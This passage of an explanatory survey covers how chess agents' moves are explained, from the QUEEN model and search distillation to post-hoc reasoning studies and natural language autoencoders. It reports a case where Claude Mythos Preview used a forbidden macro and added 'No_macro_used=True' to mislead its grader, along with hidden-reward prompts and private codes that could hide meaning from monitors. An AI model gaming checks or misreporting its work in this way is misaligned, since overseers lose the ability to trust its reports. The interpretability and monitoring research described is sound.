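QUEEN joins two existing networks, BT5 and SmolLM3. BT5 is a Leela network with 240 million parameters that keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. SmolLM3 is a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no training on chess. QUEEN connects them with *gated cross-attention*, a technique from Flamingo, a model that connects a language model to images.

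In ordinary attention, a language model's vector for one word draws on the vectors of earlier words. In cross-attention, it draws on vectors from another network. For each word, a cross-attention block does the following:

1. It converts the word's vector d into a query, and converts each square's vector into a key and a content vector vᵢ.
2. It gives each square a weight wᵢ, which is larger the better the square's key matches the query. The 64 weights add up to 1.
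3. It adds the weighted content to the word's vector:

   d_new = d + tanh(α) · Σ wᵢvᵢ

When QUEEN writes about a rook on e6, for example, a block can give most of the weight to e6 and the squares the rook attacks. The factor tanh(α) is the gate. Training adjusts α, which starts at zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the block adds nothing at first. The gate opens gradually, so the untrained bridge does not feed meaningless numbers into the language model.

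BT5's 15 layers provide 16 sets of square vectors, counting the set that enters the first layer. Each set feeds its own block in SmolLM3, which has 36 layers. Set 0's block comes before layer 0, set 1's before layer 2, and so on up to set 15's before layer 30. QUEEN therefore gets information from BT5's early layers as well as its final ones, with a separate vector for each square, whereas LLAMIA gets one vector from near the end of its chess network. Sandmann and colleagues found moves that a related network ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. QUEEN might pick up a winning move that BT5 drops in this way, though Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this.

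They did compare cross-attention with a design closer to LLAMIA's, which puts 64 extra vectors in front of the text. With cross-attention, the model answered 96.1% of the hardest training questions correctly, compared with 93.2% with the other design. On easier questions, the two designs scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

### Four stages of questions

SmolLM3 cannot interpret BT5's vectors without training. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained only the bridge, along with new tokens for the 64 squares and the 12 kinds of piece. The new tokens avoid the everyday meanings of words like "bishop" and "knight". The training questions came in four stages:

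| Stage | Example question | Answer | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | White pawn g2, white bishop g5, black pawn g7, black king g8 | 99.97% |
| Moves on the current board | Which pieces can check the black king? | The bishop on d3, by moving to h7 | 98.97% |
| Future board | If White's bishop goes to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | White pawn d4, white bishop h4 | 99.97% |
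| Moves on a future board | If White's pawn goes from e3 to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | Attackers: knight c3, pawn e4. Defenders: queen d8, knight f6, pawn c6 | 96.07% |

Each later stage repeats some earlier questions so that the model can still answer them. Questions about the future can specify up to eight moves. BT5 processes only the current board, so the language model has to work out the later board from BT5's vectors and the listed moves.

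None of these questions is about which move BT5 would play. They teach QUEEN to read the facts of the game from Leela's vectors, which helps it write accurate chess analysis but does not ensure that the analysis reflects Leela's decision. LLAMIA's bridge, by contrast, learned from the start to recover its chess network's top move.

### One round of search distillation

After this training, the model could answer questions but had never written an explanation. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol explain 15,000 positions, discarded the explanations that recommended illegal moves or serious mistakes, and trained the model on the remaining 8,602. The resulting model played at an estimated rating of 1782.

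Seven rounds of *search distillation* turned this model into QUEEN. Each round starts with about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish. For each one, the model analyses the positions one move ahead, then learns to write the combined analysis without looking at them.

Suppose one of them is the quieter position in which QUEEN recommends moving the white queen to c2. The evaluations below are adapted from QUEEN's published analysis to illustrate the procedure:

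1. *Propose.* The model explains the position and lists three promising moves: the queen move, a pawn advance to a3 and a pawn advance to e4. If Stockfish considered all three poor, its own choice would replace the worst.
2. *Explain what follows.* The model analyses the position after each move from Black's side, without seeing its first analysis. It gives Black −0.54 pawns after the queen move, 0.00 after a3 and +0.32 after e4.
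3. *Check the replies.* Stockfish checks the move the model recommends for Black in each position. If one lowers Black's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more, the procedure drops the starting position and begins again from the position the model misjudged. A badly wrong evaluation has the same effect.
4. *Merge.* A program picks the move that leaves Black worst off, which is the queen move. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into one explanation of the starting position. It can reject e4, for instance, because Black's knight then reaches g4.
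5. *Filter.* Stockfish compares the new main line with the one in the model's original explanation, at the first move where they differ. If the new move is worse or illegal, the researchers discard the new explanation.
6. *Retrain.* The model trains on the explanations that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round. It gets only the starting position, so it has to write in one attempt what previously took three separate analyses and a merge.

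Bhaskar and colleagues compare this procedure to the *Bellman update*, which recalculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Its general form, when each action leads to one known state, is

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In chess, the only reward is the final result, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. With γ = 1 the update becomes

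V(s) ← max over a of [−V(s′)]

In the example, this is the largest of 0.54, 0.00 and −0.32, so the starting position gets a value of 0.54. Search distillation treats text in a similar way, with E standing for an explanation:

E(s) ← merge(E(s′₁), E(s′₂), E(s′₃))

After one round, the model's explanations can include information that it previously found only from the position one move later. The three analyses in the next round already benefit from this, so information can travel back another move.

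Merging texts differs from the Bellman update in how it handles errors. In a game that has to end, repeating the exact Bellman update over all positions eventually produces the correct values, even from bad initial estimates. Merging texts offers no such guarantee, because a false remark about a weak pawn can pass from one explanation to the next. Stockfish corrects the moves at several points, and its evaluation replaces the number in the merged explanation, but no step checks the descriptive prose. The procedure should therefore improve QUEEN's moves much more reliably than the reasons it gives for them.

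### Playing strength, lines and prose

The estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, fell to 2434 in the fifth round, and then rose to 2559 and 2697. Each estimate comes from 32 games, so it could easily be wrong by 100 points. The fall and the 33-point gap between QUEEN and the median Grandmaster may therefore be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is much too large to be explained that way.

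The researchers also had each model analyse 1,000 tactical puzzles, and GPT-5.6-Sol graded the models' prose from 1 to 5. In the table, "sound" means that a move or line contains no serious mistake.

| | QUEEN | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rating | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 | 1822 |
| Sound first move | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 53.5% |
| Sound main line | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 35.6% |
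| Structural coherence (moves discussed) | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 | 2.82 |
| Conceptual coherence (ideas described) | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 2.94 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.96 |

The comparison dates from October 2026. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since then, so QUEEN's lead over general-purpose models may be smaller now. The result is still impressive for a model with about 4 billion parameters.

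QUEEN's small lead in sound lines comes entirely from its first moves. When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound 75% of the time for QUEEN, 79% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 81% for Gemini. This comparison is slightly unfair to QUEEN, which probably found the first move in more of the hard puzzles. Still, in a quarter of the puzzles where QUEEN recommended a good move, the line meant to justify it contained a serious mistake. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, QUEEN's first move was sound 97.1% of the time and its whole line 66.6%.

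The prose is even weaker. On the grading scale for conceptual coherence, a text gets a 3 if it has serious errors about patterns and themes that do not change its verdict, and a 2 if most of its ideas are wrong. QUEEN's published analysis of the queen move includes the claim that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, which is a basic error because Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

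Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that such errors spread through the merging step. They still conclude that QUEEN's prose is about as coherent as the leading models'. This holds for the moves it discusses but not for the ideas it describes, on which only C1 scored lower. The model that graded QUEEN's explanations also graded its own, and it had written QUEEN's first examples.

### Removing the encoder or the questions

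The researchers removed one part at a time to find out what each contributes. They did this only for the model before the seven rounds, because each round uses a lot of resources.

| Version | Estimated rating | Sound first move in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Board as text instead of BT5 | 514 | 9.7% |
| No question stages | 514 | 1.3% |

A model that loses every game gets a rating of 514. The version without BT5 had the same information about the board and the same questions, so BT5's vectors supply chess knowledge that SmolLM3 did not acquire from this training. It is unknown whether seven rounds of search distillation could have made up for the missing vectors.

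The other result is weaker evidence about the questions themselves. The bridge's gates start closed, and training on GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations lasted only 2,100 steps, compared with up to 240,000 for the questions. Without the questions, the gates may have had too little training to open. Other long training, such as predicting BT5's moves, might have worked as well.

The researchers also replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with program-generated sentences based on Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation terms. This version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for QUEEN at the same stage. QUEEN's playing strength therefore doesn't depend on imitating a leading language model.

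Both versions recommend the queen move in the quieter position, but with different plans. QUEEN's plan is to bring a rook to d1 before advancing the e-pawn, while the other version's is to advance the pawn immediately. The two versions read the same chess network, but their reasons for the move may still differ. The explanations may or may not be correct about their own models.

### Whose decision the text explains

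QUEEN might have learned to reconstruct Leela's preferred move and then attach reasons to it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested for this in 1,000 positions where at least five moves were within 3 percentage points of Stockfish's choice in expected win rate. QUEEN chose the same move as Leela in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five moves in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%.

QUEEN and Leela choose different moves in 53.8% of positions. In those positions, QUEEN explains a move that Leela would not have played, so its text cannot be a report on Leela's decision. Even when the two networks choose the same move, they may do so for different reasons. A developer therefore can't rely on QUEEN's explanations to learn why BT5 made a mistake.

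The researchers also conclude that QUEEN uses Leela's vectors to make its own selection instead of reproducing Leela's policy. The evidence for this is weaker, because when five moves are almost equally good, even an imperfect copy of Leela's policy would often pick a different move than Leela. And a model that makes its own selection can still choose the move first and generate the reasons afterwards.

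Explaining one's own move differs from explaining another agent's. When LLAMIA describes a choice by its chess network, the network has already chosen, so the description can be accurate but cannot affect the choice. QUEEN's words come before its move and could help cause it. QUEEN may also have information about itself that an outside observer lacks, an idea that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, calls the *privileged access hypothesis*.

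The evidence for privileged access is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to describe their own internal processes did so more accurately than other models trained to describe those same processes, even when the other models were more capable. But the review also cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models. QUEEN was not trained to describe itself. No one compared its stated reasons with what happens inside it at any stage, so any accurate self-description would be a by-product of learning to write about chess.

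The scores for strength, lines and prose do not measure whether the commentary played a part in choosing the move. A program that took its move and main line from Stockfish and had a good language model write the commentary would probably beat QUEEN on every measure in the table, even though its commentary would have had no effect on the move.

### Whether the prose decides the move

As with C1, the analysis comes before the final move and can influence it. The published example shows why this order is weak evidence that the analysis does influence the move. QUEEN outputs one paragraph of general description, then a statement that the queen move is best, and only then the main line and a discussion of e4 and a3. These later passages cannot have affected that statement, and the labelled field at the end may just repeat the move it named.

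QUEEN learned this pattern from its training text. In the merging step, a program chose the best move by comparing evaluations before Qwen wrote anything, and Qwen was told not to overrule it. QUEEN therefore learned, as C1 did, from text written after the answer was fixed. Unlike C1's teacher, Qwen had analyses of the rejected moves, including the evaluations that the program had compared. But QUEEN makes no such comparison when it plays. It writes about the position after e4 as if it had just examined it, without running BT5 on that position.

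The architecture also lets QUEEN choose a move without relying on its explanation. Cross-attention works at every token, so QUEEN can use BT5's vectors directly as it writes the move. Those vectors are enough for BT5 to play very well without any prose.

Experiments on other language models show that choices can form before the reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and trained probes on their hidden states just before they began to reason. On most tasks, the probes ranked a question the model would answer "yes" above one it would answer "no" more than 90% of the time. When the researchers pushed the hidden state towards the opposite answer, the models often changed their answer and gave reasons for the new one. One model supported its new answer to a sports question by stating that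 Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that models rationalized in a similar way when the researchers changed their decisions about whether to use a tool.

However, the probes in the first study did worse on logic puzzles, where they scored between 0.69 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance). Reasoning in words also improved accuracy most on that task, so the models were probably working out part of the answer as they wrote. QUEEN might similarly choose a natural recapture before the first word but need the text to work through a long combination.

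Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a chess model on single best moves, and its answers often had no connection to its reasoning. They suspect that the model chose its move early, and suggest that it could find good moves internally but could not reason well in words. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) studied a chess model that produces vectors instead of words before its move. Replacing these vectors with one fixed vector, or adding random noise to them, did not change the share of legal moves. A model can therefore produce intermediate steps whose content does not affect the outcome. At best, only 61% of this model's moves were legal, so the result may not apply to a much stronger player like QUEEN.

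A direct test would change QUEEN's reasons while leaving the board and BT5's vectors alone. In the quieter position, it could work like this:

1. Let QUEEN write its analysis, but stop it just before it names a best move.
2. Insert a false reason that favours the pawn advance to e4 without naming it, such as a claim that Black's knight can never safely reach g4.
3. Let QUEEN continue, and record how likely it is to choose each move.
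4. Repeat with a harmless rewording, with an analysis of another position, and with no analysis at all.

If the false reason makes e4 much more likely and the rewording does not, QUEEN's written reasons influence its choice. If QUEEN plays the queen move every time, even with no analysis, the written reasons do not determine the move, though the factors they mention still might. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report such a test.

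Stopping before the move is named matters because language models tend to copy stated answers. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to arithmetic problems, with errors introduced into the last third of the text. The errors lowered the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended by stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia first removed that statement. Smaller models also tended to follow a wrong final answer even when all the working was correct, while a model with 32 billion parameters almost never did. SmolLM3 is in the size range where copying was strong. If an experimenter replaced "queen to c2" with "pawn to e4" in the analysis, QUEEN would probably play the pawn move, which would reveal very little about its reasons.

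Removing only the name of the move may not hide it, since mentions of squares and pieces can also reveal it. Parfenova asked two language models to identify the move from its explanation. They succeeded about 70% of the time with the full text, but at most 7% after she removed the move and other direct hints. The false reason in the test should therefore not mention e4 or the pawn that goes there.

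The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in a model's mathematical reasoning after which its final answer no longer changed. Corrupting 20% of the text before this point left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the corruption came after it. In QUEEN's text, such a point would most likely fall at or before the sentence that first names the best move. An experimenter could edit the discussion of e4 before and after that sentence. If only the earlier edits change the move, then QUEEN's later explanation of why it rejected e4 did not affect its choice.

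Even with a direct view of the board, QUEEN might still follow a false reason. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that plans movements from images. The researchers gave the model reasoning that described the scene correctly but drew the opposite conclusion about direction. Its performance fell almost as much as when they inserted the same fixed text every time, so the text strongly influenced the model even though it could still see the scene. But the altered text still stated a direction, which the model may have copied without following the argument. The test on QUEEN would avoid this problem by leaving out the conclusion.

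## Training text from which the decision can be recovered

Training can reward a text for the information it carries about the agent, either because a reader can work out the agent's action from it or because a second network can use it to rebuild the agent's hidden state. The rewards that trained C1 and LLAMIA did not depend on what a reader could learn about the agent.

### Recovering the action

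Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a language model to explain a decision without telling it what the agent decided. This explainer sees only the context, which in a game is the sequence of states, actions and rewards so far. Hiding the action stops the explainer from simply restating it. For the g3 puzzle, the procedure would work like this:

1. The explainer sees the position and writes a few sentences of reasoning.
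2. Several other language models read the position and the sentences, and score each legal move as the likely decision.
3. A reward model, which has learned from such scores, estimates how strongly a reader would now expect the knight move that the agent actually played.
4. Training makes texts with high rewards more likely.

The explainer also earns a reward for each sentence. If one sentence raises the expected probability of the knight move from 10% to 30% and the next raises it to 80%, the explainer earns 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

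The reward model is a *rectified flow*, a type of network that some image generators use to turn random noise into pictures. Here it turns noise into a list of scores, one for each possible action. Suppose there are three actions and a reader scores them z₁ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Training draws a random list, such as z₀ = (0.1, −0.4, 0.9), and picks a point on the straight line between the two:

z_t = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀

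Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the point is (0.4, −0.1, 0.5). The network receives this point, t, the context and the explanation, and learns to output the direction z₁ − z₀, which is (0.6, 0.6, −0.8). After training, it starts from new random lists and follows the directions it outputs for a few steps. Different starting lists can lead to different scores, which represent disagreement among readers. The reward is the average score of the agent's real action.

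Yang and colleagues use this model because language models are imperfect substitutes for human readers. They prove that the flow's scores stay within a certain distance of human judgements if the language models' scores equal human scores plus random noise of the same form as the flow's starting noise. This assumption may not hold. For example, if all the language models score confident writing too highly, their errors are not random, and the flow will learn the same bias.

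The researchers tested the method on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle, and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, where the agent is a language model. It outperformed other ways of training the explainer by 1.9% to 18.2%. Using the language models' scores without the flow lowered performance by 6.9% to 12.4%. Human judges rated its explanations highest for accuracy, logic, usefulness and ease of reading. StarCraft has an opponent, unlike most tests outside board games, but the game's program controls the enemy units and does not read the explanations.

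This reward has an advantage over C1's because it depends on the agent's move rather than the best move. In the position where BT4 preferred a pawn capture on g7 to an immediate mate, a text favoring the mate would receive little reward. But the explainer could lead readers to the pawn capture by claiming that it opens lines towards Black's king, without mentioning the pawn on g2 that actually made BT4 pass over the mate. The explainer has no access to the agent's hidden state, so its reasons are rationalizations, even if they predict the action well.

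The explainer can also guess the action and name it. If the text ends "so the knight goes to g3", the reader's task is trivial. Forward simulation has the same weakness as a test. On multiple-choice questions, the explainer may not need to know anything about the agent, since a capable agent usually picks the correct answer.

### From hidden state to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reward a text for preserving the hidden state instead of the action. They work mainly at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, and the agent they study is itself a language model. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, the compressed form is ordinary text:

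1. The agent reads some text, and the researchers record its hidden state h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A *verbalizer* receives h in place of one word's vector in a fixed instruction, and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. A *reconstructor* reads only those passages and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring ĥ closer to h.

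The verbalizer starts as a copy of the agent, and the reconstructor as a copy of the agent's layers up to the one that produced h. In the form used by Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the loss is

L = E[1 − cos(ĥ, h)]

where cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and E is the average over many hidden states and the texts that describe them. The quantity inside the brackets is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the squared distance between the vectors. As Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) show in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the two forms differ only by a constant factor once the vectors have a fixed length. For length 1,

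|h − ĥ|² = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(ĥ, h) = 2(1 − cos(ĥ, h))

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, as LLAMIA did, with a better reconstruction earning a higher reward.

The loss doesn't require readable English, and without some preparation the verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This means the verbalizer begins by imitating Claude's guesses about another model, made without access to the hidden state. A penalty during later training keeps its writing close to the style of those summaries.

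The researchers measure quality by the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training on three Claude models.

One of their experiments resembles the tests for look-ahead in Leela. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in that text to fit "mouse" instead, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to Claude's hidden state. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and about half the time ended it with "mouse"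 or "house" instead. This is causal evidence that Claude had planned the rhyme, but it comes from changing the hidden state, not from the reconstruction score.

### Which game agents an autoencoder can read

The method needs an agent whose copies can read and write English, so it works on language models but not on Leela's network. It could be used on C1 or on the language model inside QUEEN. For QUEEN, it might show what the language model does with BT5's vectors, but not how BT5 computed them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA trained on one language model usually also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, so a model lightly fine-tuned on a game might not need a new NLA.

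Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not test their method on a game. Their closest case to a decision against an opponent comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's text described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's own output never mentioned a grader.

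To study such behaviour in a simpler setting, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hidden instruction that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered Claude's hidden state to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the change may have acted like a new instruction. The result would then show that the hidden state influenced the choice, but not that it was a belief about rewards.

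Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on language models trained to keep a secret word. They subtracted the original model's hidden state from the trained model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer. Its text revealed the word for most of the trained models. Finding a secret word is a bit like finding out which card a player holds, but it does not involve a plan that depends on an opponent's reply.

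### Asking the hidden state a question

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden state, such as whether the agent expects to deliver checkmate on h6. Denamganaï describes oracles made by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study and adding the hidden state to the vectors the copy computes for a placeholder token. The oracles learn from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came next.

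For a game agent, the questions with known answers would include which move it prefers, how it evaluates the position and what its main line is. LLAMIA's bridge learned from questions like these. There is no comparable collection of correct answers to "why did you prefer this move?", so an oracle would have to generalize from questions about what the agent does to questions about why it does it.

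Another reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted descriptions is that an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone, while a verbalizer gets no such hint. A verbalizer mentioning a mate on h6 unprompted is therefore better evidence than an oracle answering yes when asked about one. The researchers also trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names for an answer about bypassing an electronic lock. Training on a single, narrow set of questions probably made these problems worse.

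### Private codes and copied input

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "queen" for the king and "king" for the queen. If the reconstructor swaps the words back before rebuilding the hidden state, the loss stays the same, but a human reader gets the wrong piece every time. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so even a high score cannot guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

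Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Private codes are still a risk, because in some early runs without the preparation stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction scores rose.

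Denamganaï tested two published NLAs by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. For the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor did as well as the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better, which suggests that it and the verbalizer shared a partly private code. Denamganaï also cites a study of an NLA that started from implausible claims. That NLA reconstructed hidden states almost as well as the standard version, even though judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

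The verbalizer can also succeed by copying the agent's input. The reconstructor contains a copy of the agent's early layers, so it could recompute the hidden state from the copied text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers sometimes quoted whole sentences from the input. The verbalizers could not copy an entire input because their text has fewer than 500 tokens and the inputs were longer.

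Chess would not have this protection. A list of pieces and squares easily fits into 500 tokens, and so does a typical analysis by C1. A verbalizer trained on C1 could reproduce the position and the analysis so far, and get a nearly perfect score without adding anything a reader could not already see. To prevent this, a designer would have to set a much lower token limit or penalize copying.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

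Even an original text in plain English can earn a high score without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a text saying that a hidden state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to produce the right vector from the mention of those words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score and could be false. If the claim does affect the score, training rewards it for moving the vector in the right direction, whether or not it is true.

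They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The answer would probably not have changed in this way if the feature had not played the role the researchers attributed to it. A reconstruction score provides no comparable test for exposing a false account of what a state does.

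Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from a text worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right topic. These claims were all about the agent's input, so the experiment tested none about its reasons. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training, although reconstruction improved.

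The score therefore cannot establish whether an explanation is true, though the explanations may still be true. Denamganaï tested how much readers can learn from them, using 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a generator wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two claims altered. Readers then had to rank the true account above the false ones. The test score is a normalized gain like the one Mayne and colleagues used, but the baseline is the performance of a reader with mismatched evidence.

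| What a language model read before ranking the accounts | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 92–100% |
| The verbalizer's text, for Gemma | about 25% |
| An activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| The verbalizer's text, for Qwen | 12% |
| The words the hidden state most directly predicts | at most 7% |

Readers did much better when they only had to identify which conversation an account described, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Denamganaï had predicted this difference because NLA training never requires a text to rule out a false description.

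The low gains are a serious problem for explaining moves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's general themes are more reliable than its details, and they advise reading for themes, especially ones that recur at several tokens. But a theme such as "attack on the king" fits both the knight sacrifice in the g3 puzzle and the losing queen check, and an NLA is most likely to get the details that distinguish them wrong.

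Denamganaï also tested whether readers could tell why a model had given an answer. Some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed its answer. A linear probe could find this information in the hidden state, but the verbalizers' texts never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of the information from them. The g2 pawn in BT4's position is a similar kind of cause to the hint.

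### Attempts to improve the explanations

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried several changes to an NLA for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Give the verbalizer vectors from 28 layers instead of one | It found more secret words and concepts that are easier to detect in early layers |
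| Add a weighted combination of vectors from earlier tokens | It was better at revealing when a book was written, with little change elsewhere |
| Reward true claims and penalize false ones in the last 50 rounds | Claims about the input became much more accurate, but the verbalizer noticed fewer artificially inserted concepts |
| Train on averages over 4 to 256 tokens as well as single tokens | It found more secret words and inserted concepts when reading wide averages, which make long texts cheaper to cover |

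Bazzani and Mossing combined the first three changes, and the resulting NLA beat the standard one on most of their tests. Using several layers could be particularly useful for a game agent, since Leela's network sometimes favors a winning move in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. But the reconstructor still had to rebuild only one layer's vector, so training did little to reward the verbalizer for describing information found only in the other layers.

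The reward for true claims worked only as a short final stage. When the researchers used it throughout training, the texts became vague, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to be false. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the input. For a chess agent, it could correct a false statement about which square a knight is on, but not a false reason for moving the knight.

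The improved NLA was no better than the standard one at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions. They cite a study in which several methods of reading hidden states, including NLAs, predicted the effects of changes to a prompt no better than a reader with only the transcript. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this suggestion because it found the hint's effect in the hidden state, even though the verbalizer's description omitted it. The two papers used different models and questions, so this evidence is not conclusive.

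Longer training can make such omissions worse. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the verbalizers became less likely to name a plausible method that the model had used to solve a maths problem, and worse at revealing when a book was written. The researchers suggest that details useful for rebuilding the vector may have crowded out details useful to a reader. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction score could therefore get worse explanations.

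The texts do contain information that is hard to get in other ways. Across 32 ways of asking, Qwen usually estimated a blogger's age or a student's native language more accurately from NLA texts than from the original writing. Its hidden state therefore contained clues that it did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate from the original writing alone, so these clues were not found only in Qwen's hidden state.

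In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect hidden states directly. Anthropic now uses tools that translate hidden states into text as the basis for monitoring models in use. A monitor can help without giving a complete explanation, because it only has to flag suspicious cases for someone to investigate. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, even for this purpose.

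## Describing a decision when the opponent has several replies

Yang and colleagues' reward encourages explanations that let a reader recover the agent's current move, but such an explanation can still leave the reader not knowing how the agent would continue once the opponent replies. This cannot happen in the g3 puzzle, because White has only one legal reply to the knight sacrifice and the rook then mates. Most moves leave the opponent a choice, so the explanation has to include an answer to each good reply.

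Cui and colleagues print a puzzle of this kind. Black's king on d7 is in check and captures the white rook on d6. An engine's three best replies for White, with its best answer to each, are:

- White's queen captures the queen on b6, and Black's a-pawn recaptures.
- White's bishop captures a knight on c6, and Black's queen captures the white queen on b7.
- White's knight gives check on e8, and a black rook captures it.

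When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 only the main line, it described the queen trade and no other reply. A player relying on that text would have no guidance if the opponent captured with the bishop instead, and could easily take the bishop rather than the queen.

The reason for a move is therefore a tree that branches wherever the opponent can choose. *A different take on the best-first game tree pruning algorithms* (2019) defines a strategy as such a tree, with one planned answer to every opposing move, and sets its value to the lowest value among its final positions. It uses the lowest value because, once the player has fixed the answers, only the opponent still has choices to make. For example, a plan with good answers to two replies and a losing answer to a third will lose if the opponent finds the third reply.

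### Measuring what the worst opponent can do

*Exploitability* makes this idea precise. For a strategy π, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure the loss

v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is the player's result when both sides play optimally, b(π) is the *best response* (the opposing strategy that does most damage to π), and v(π, b(π)) is the player's result against it.

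In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, so v* is 0. Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every round, which wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time. The player then averages −0.25 per round, so the exploitability is 0.25. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing evenly at random has an exploitability of 0.

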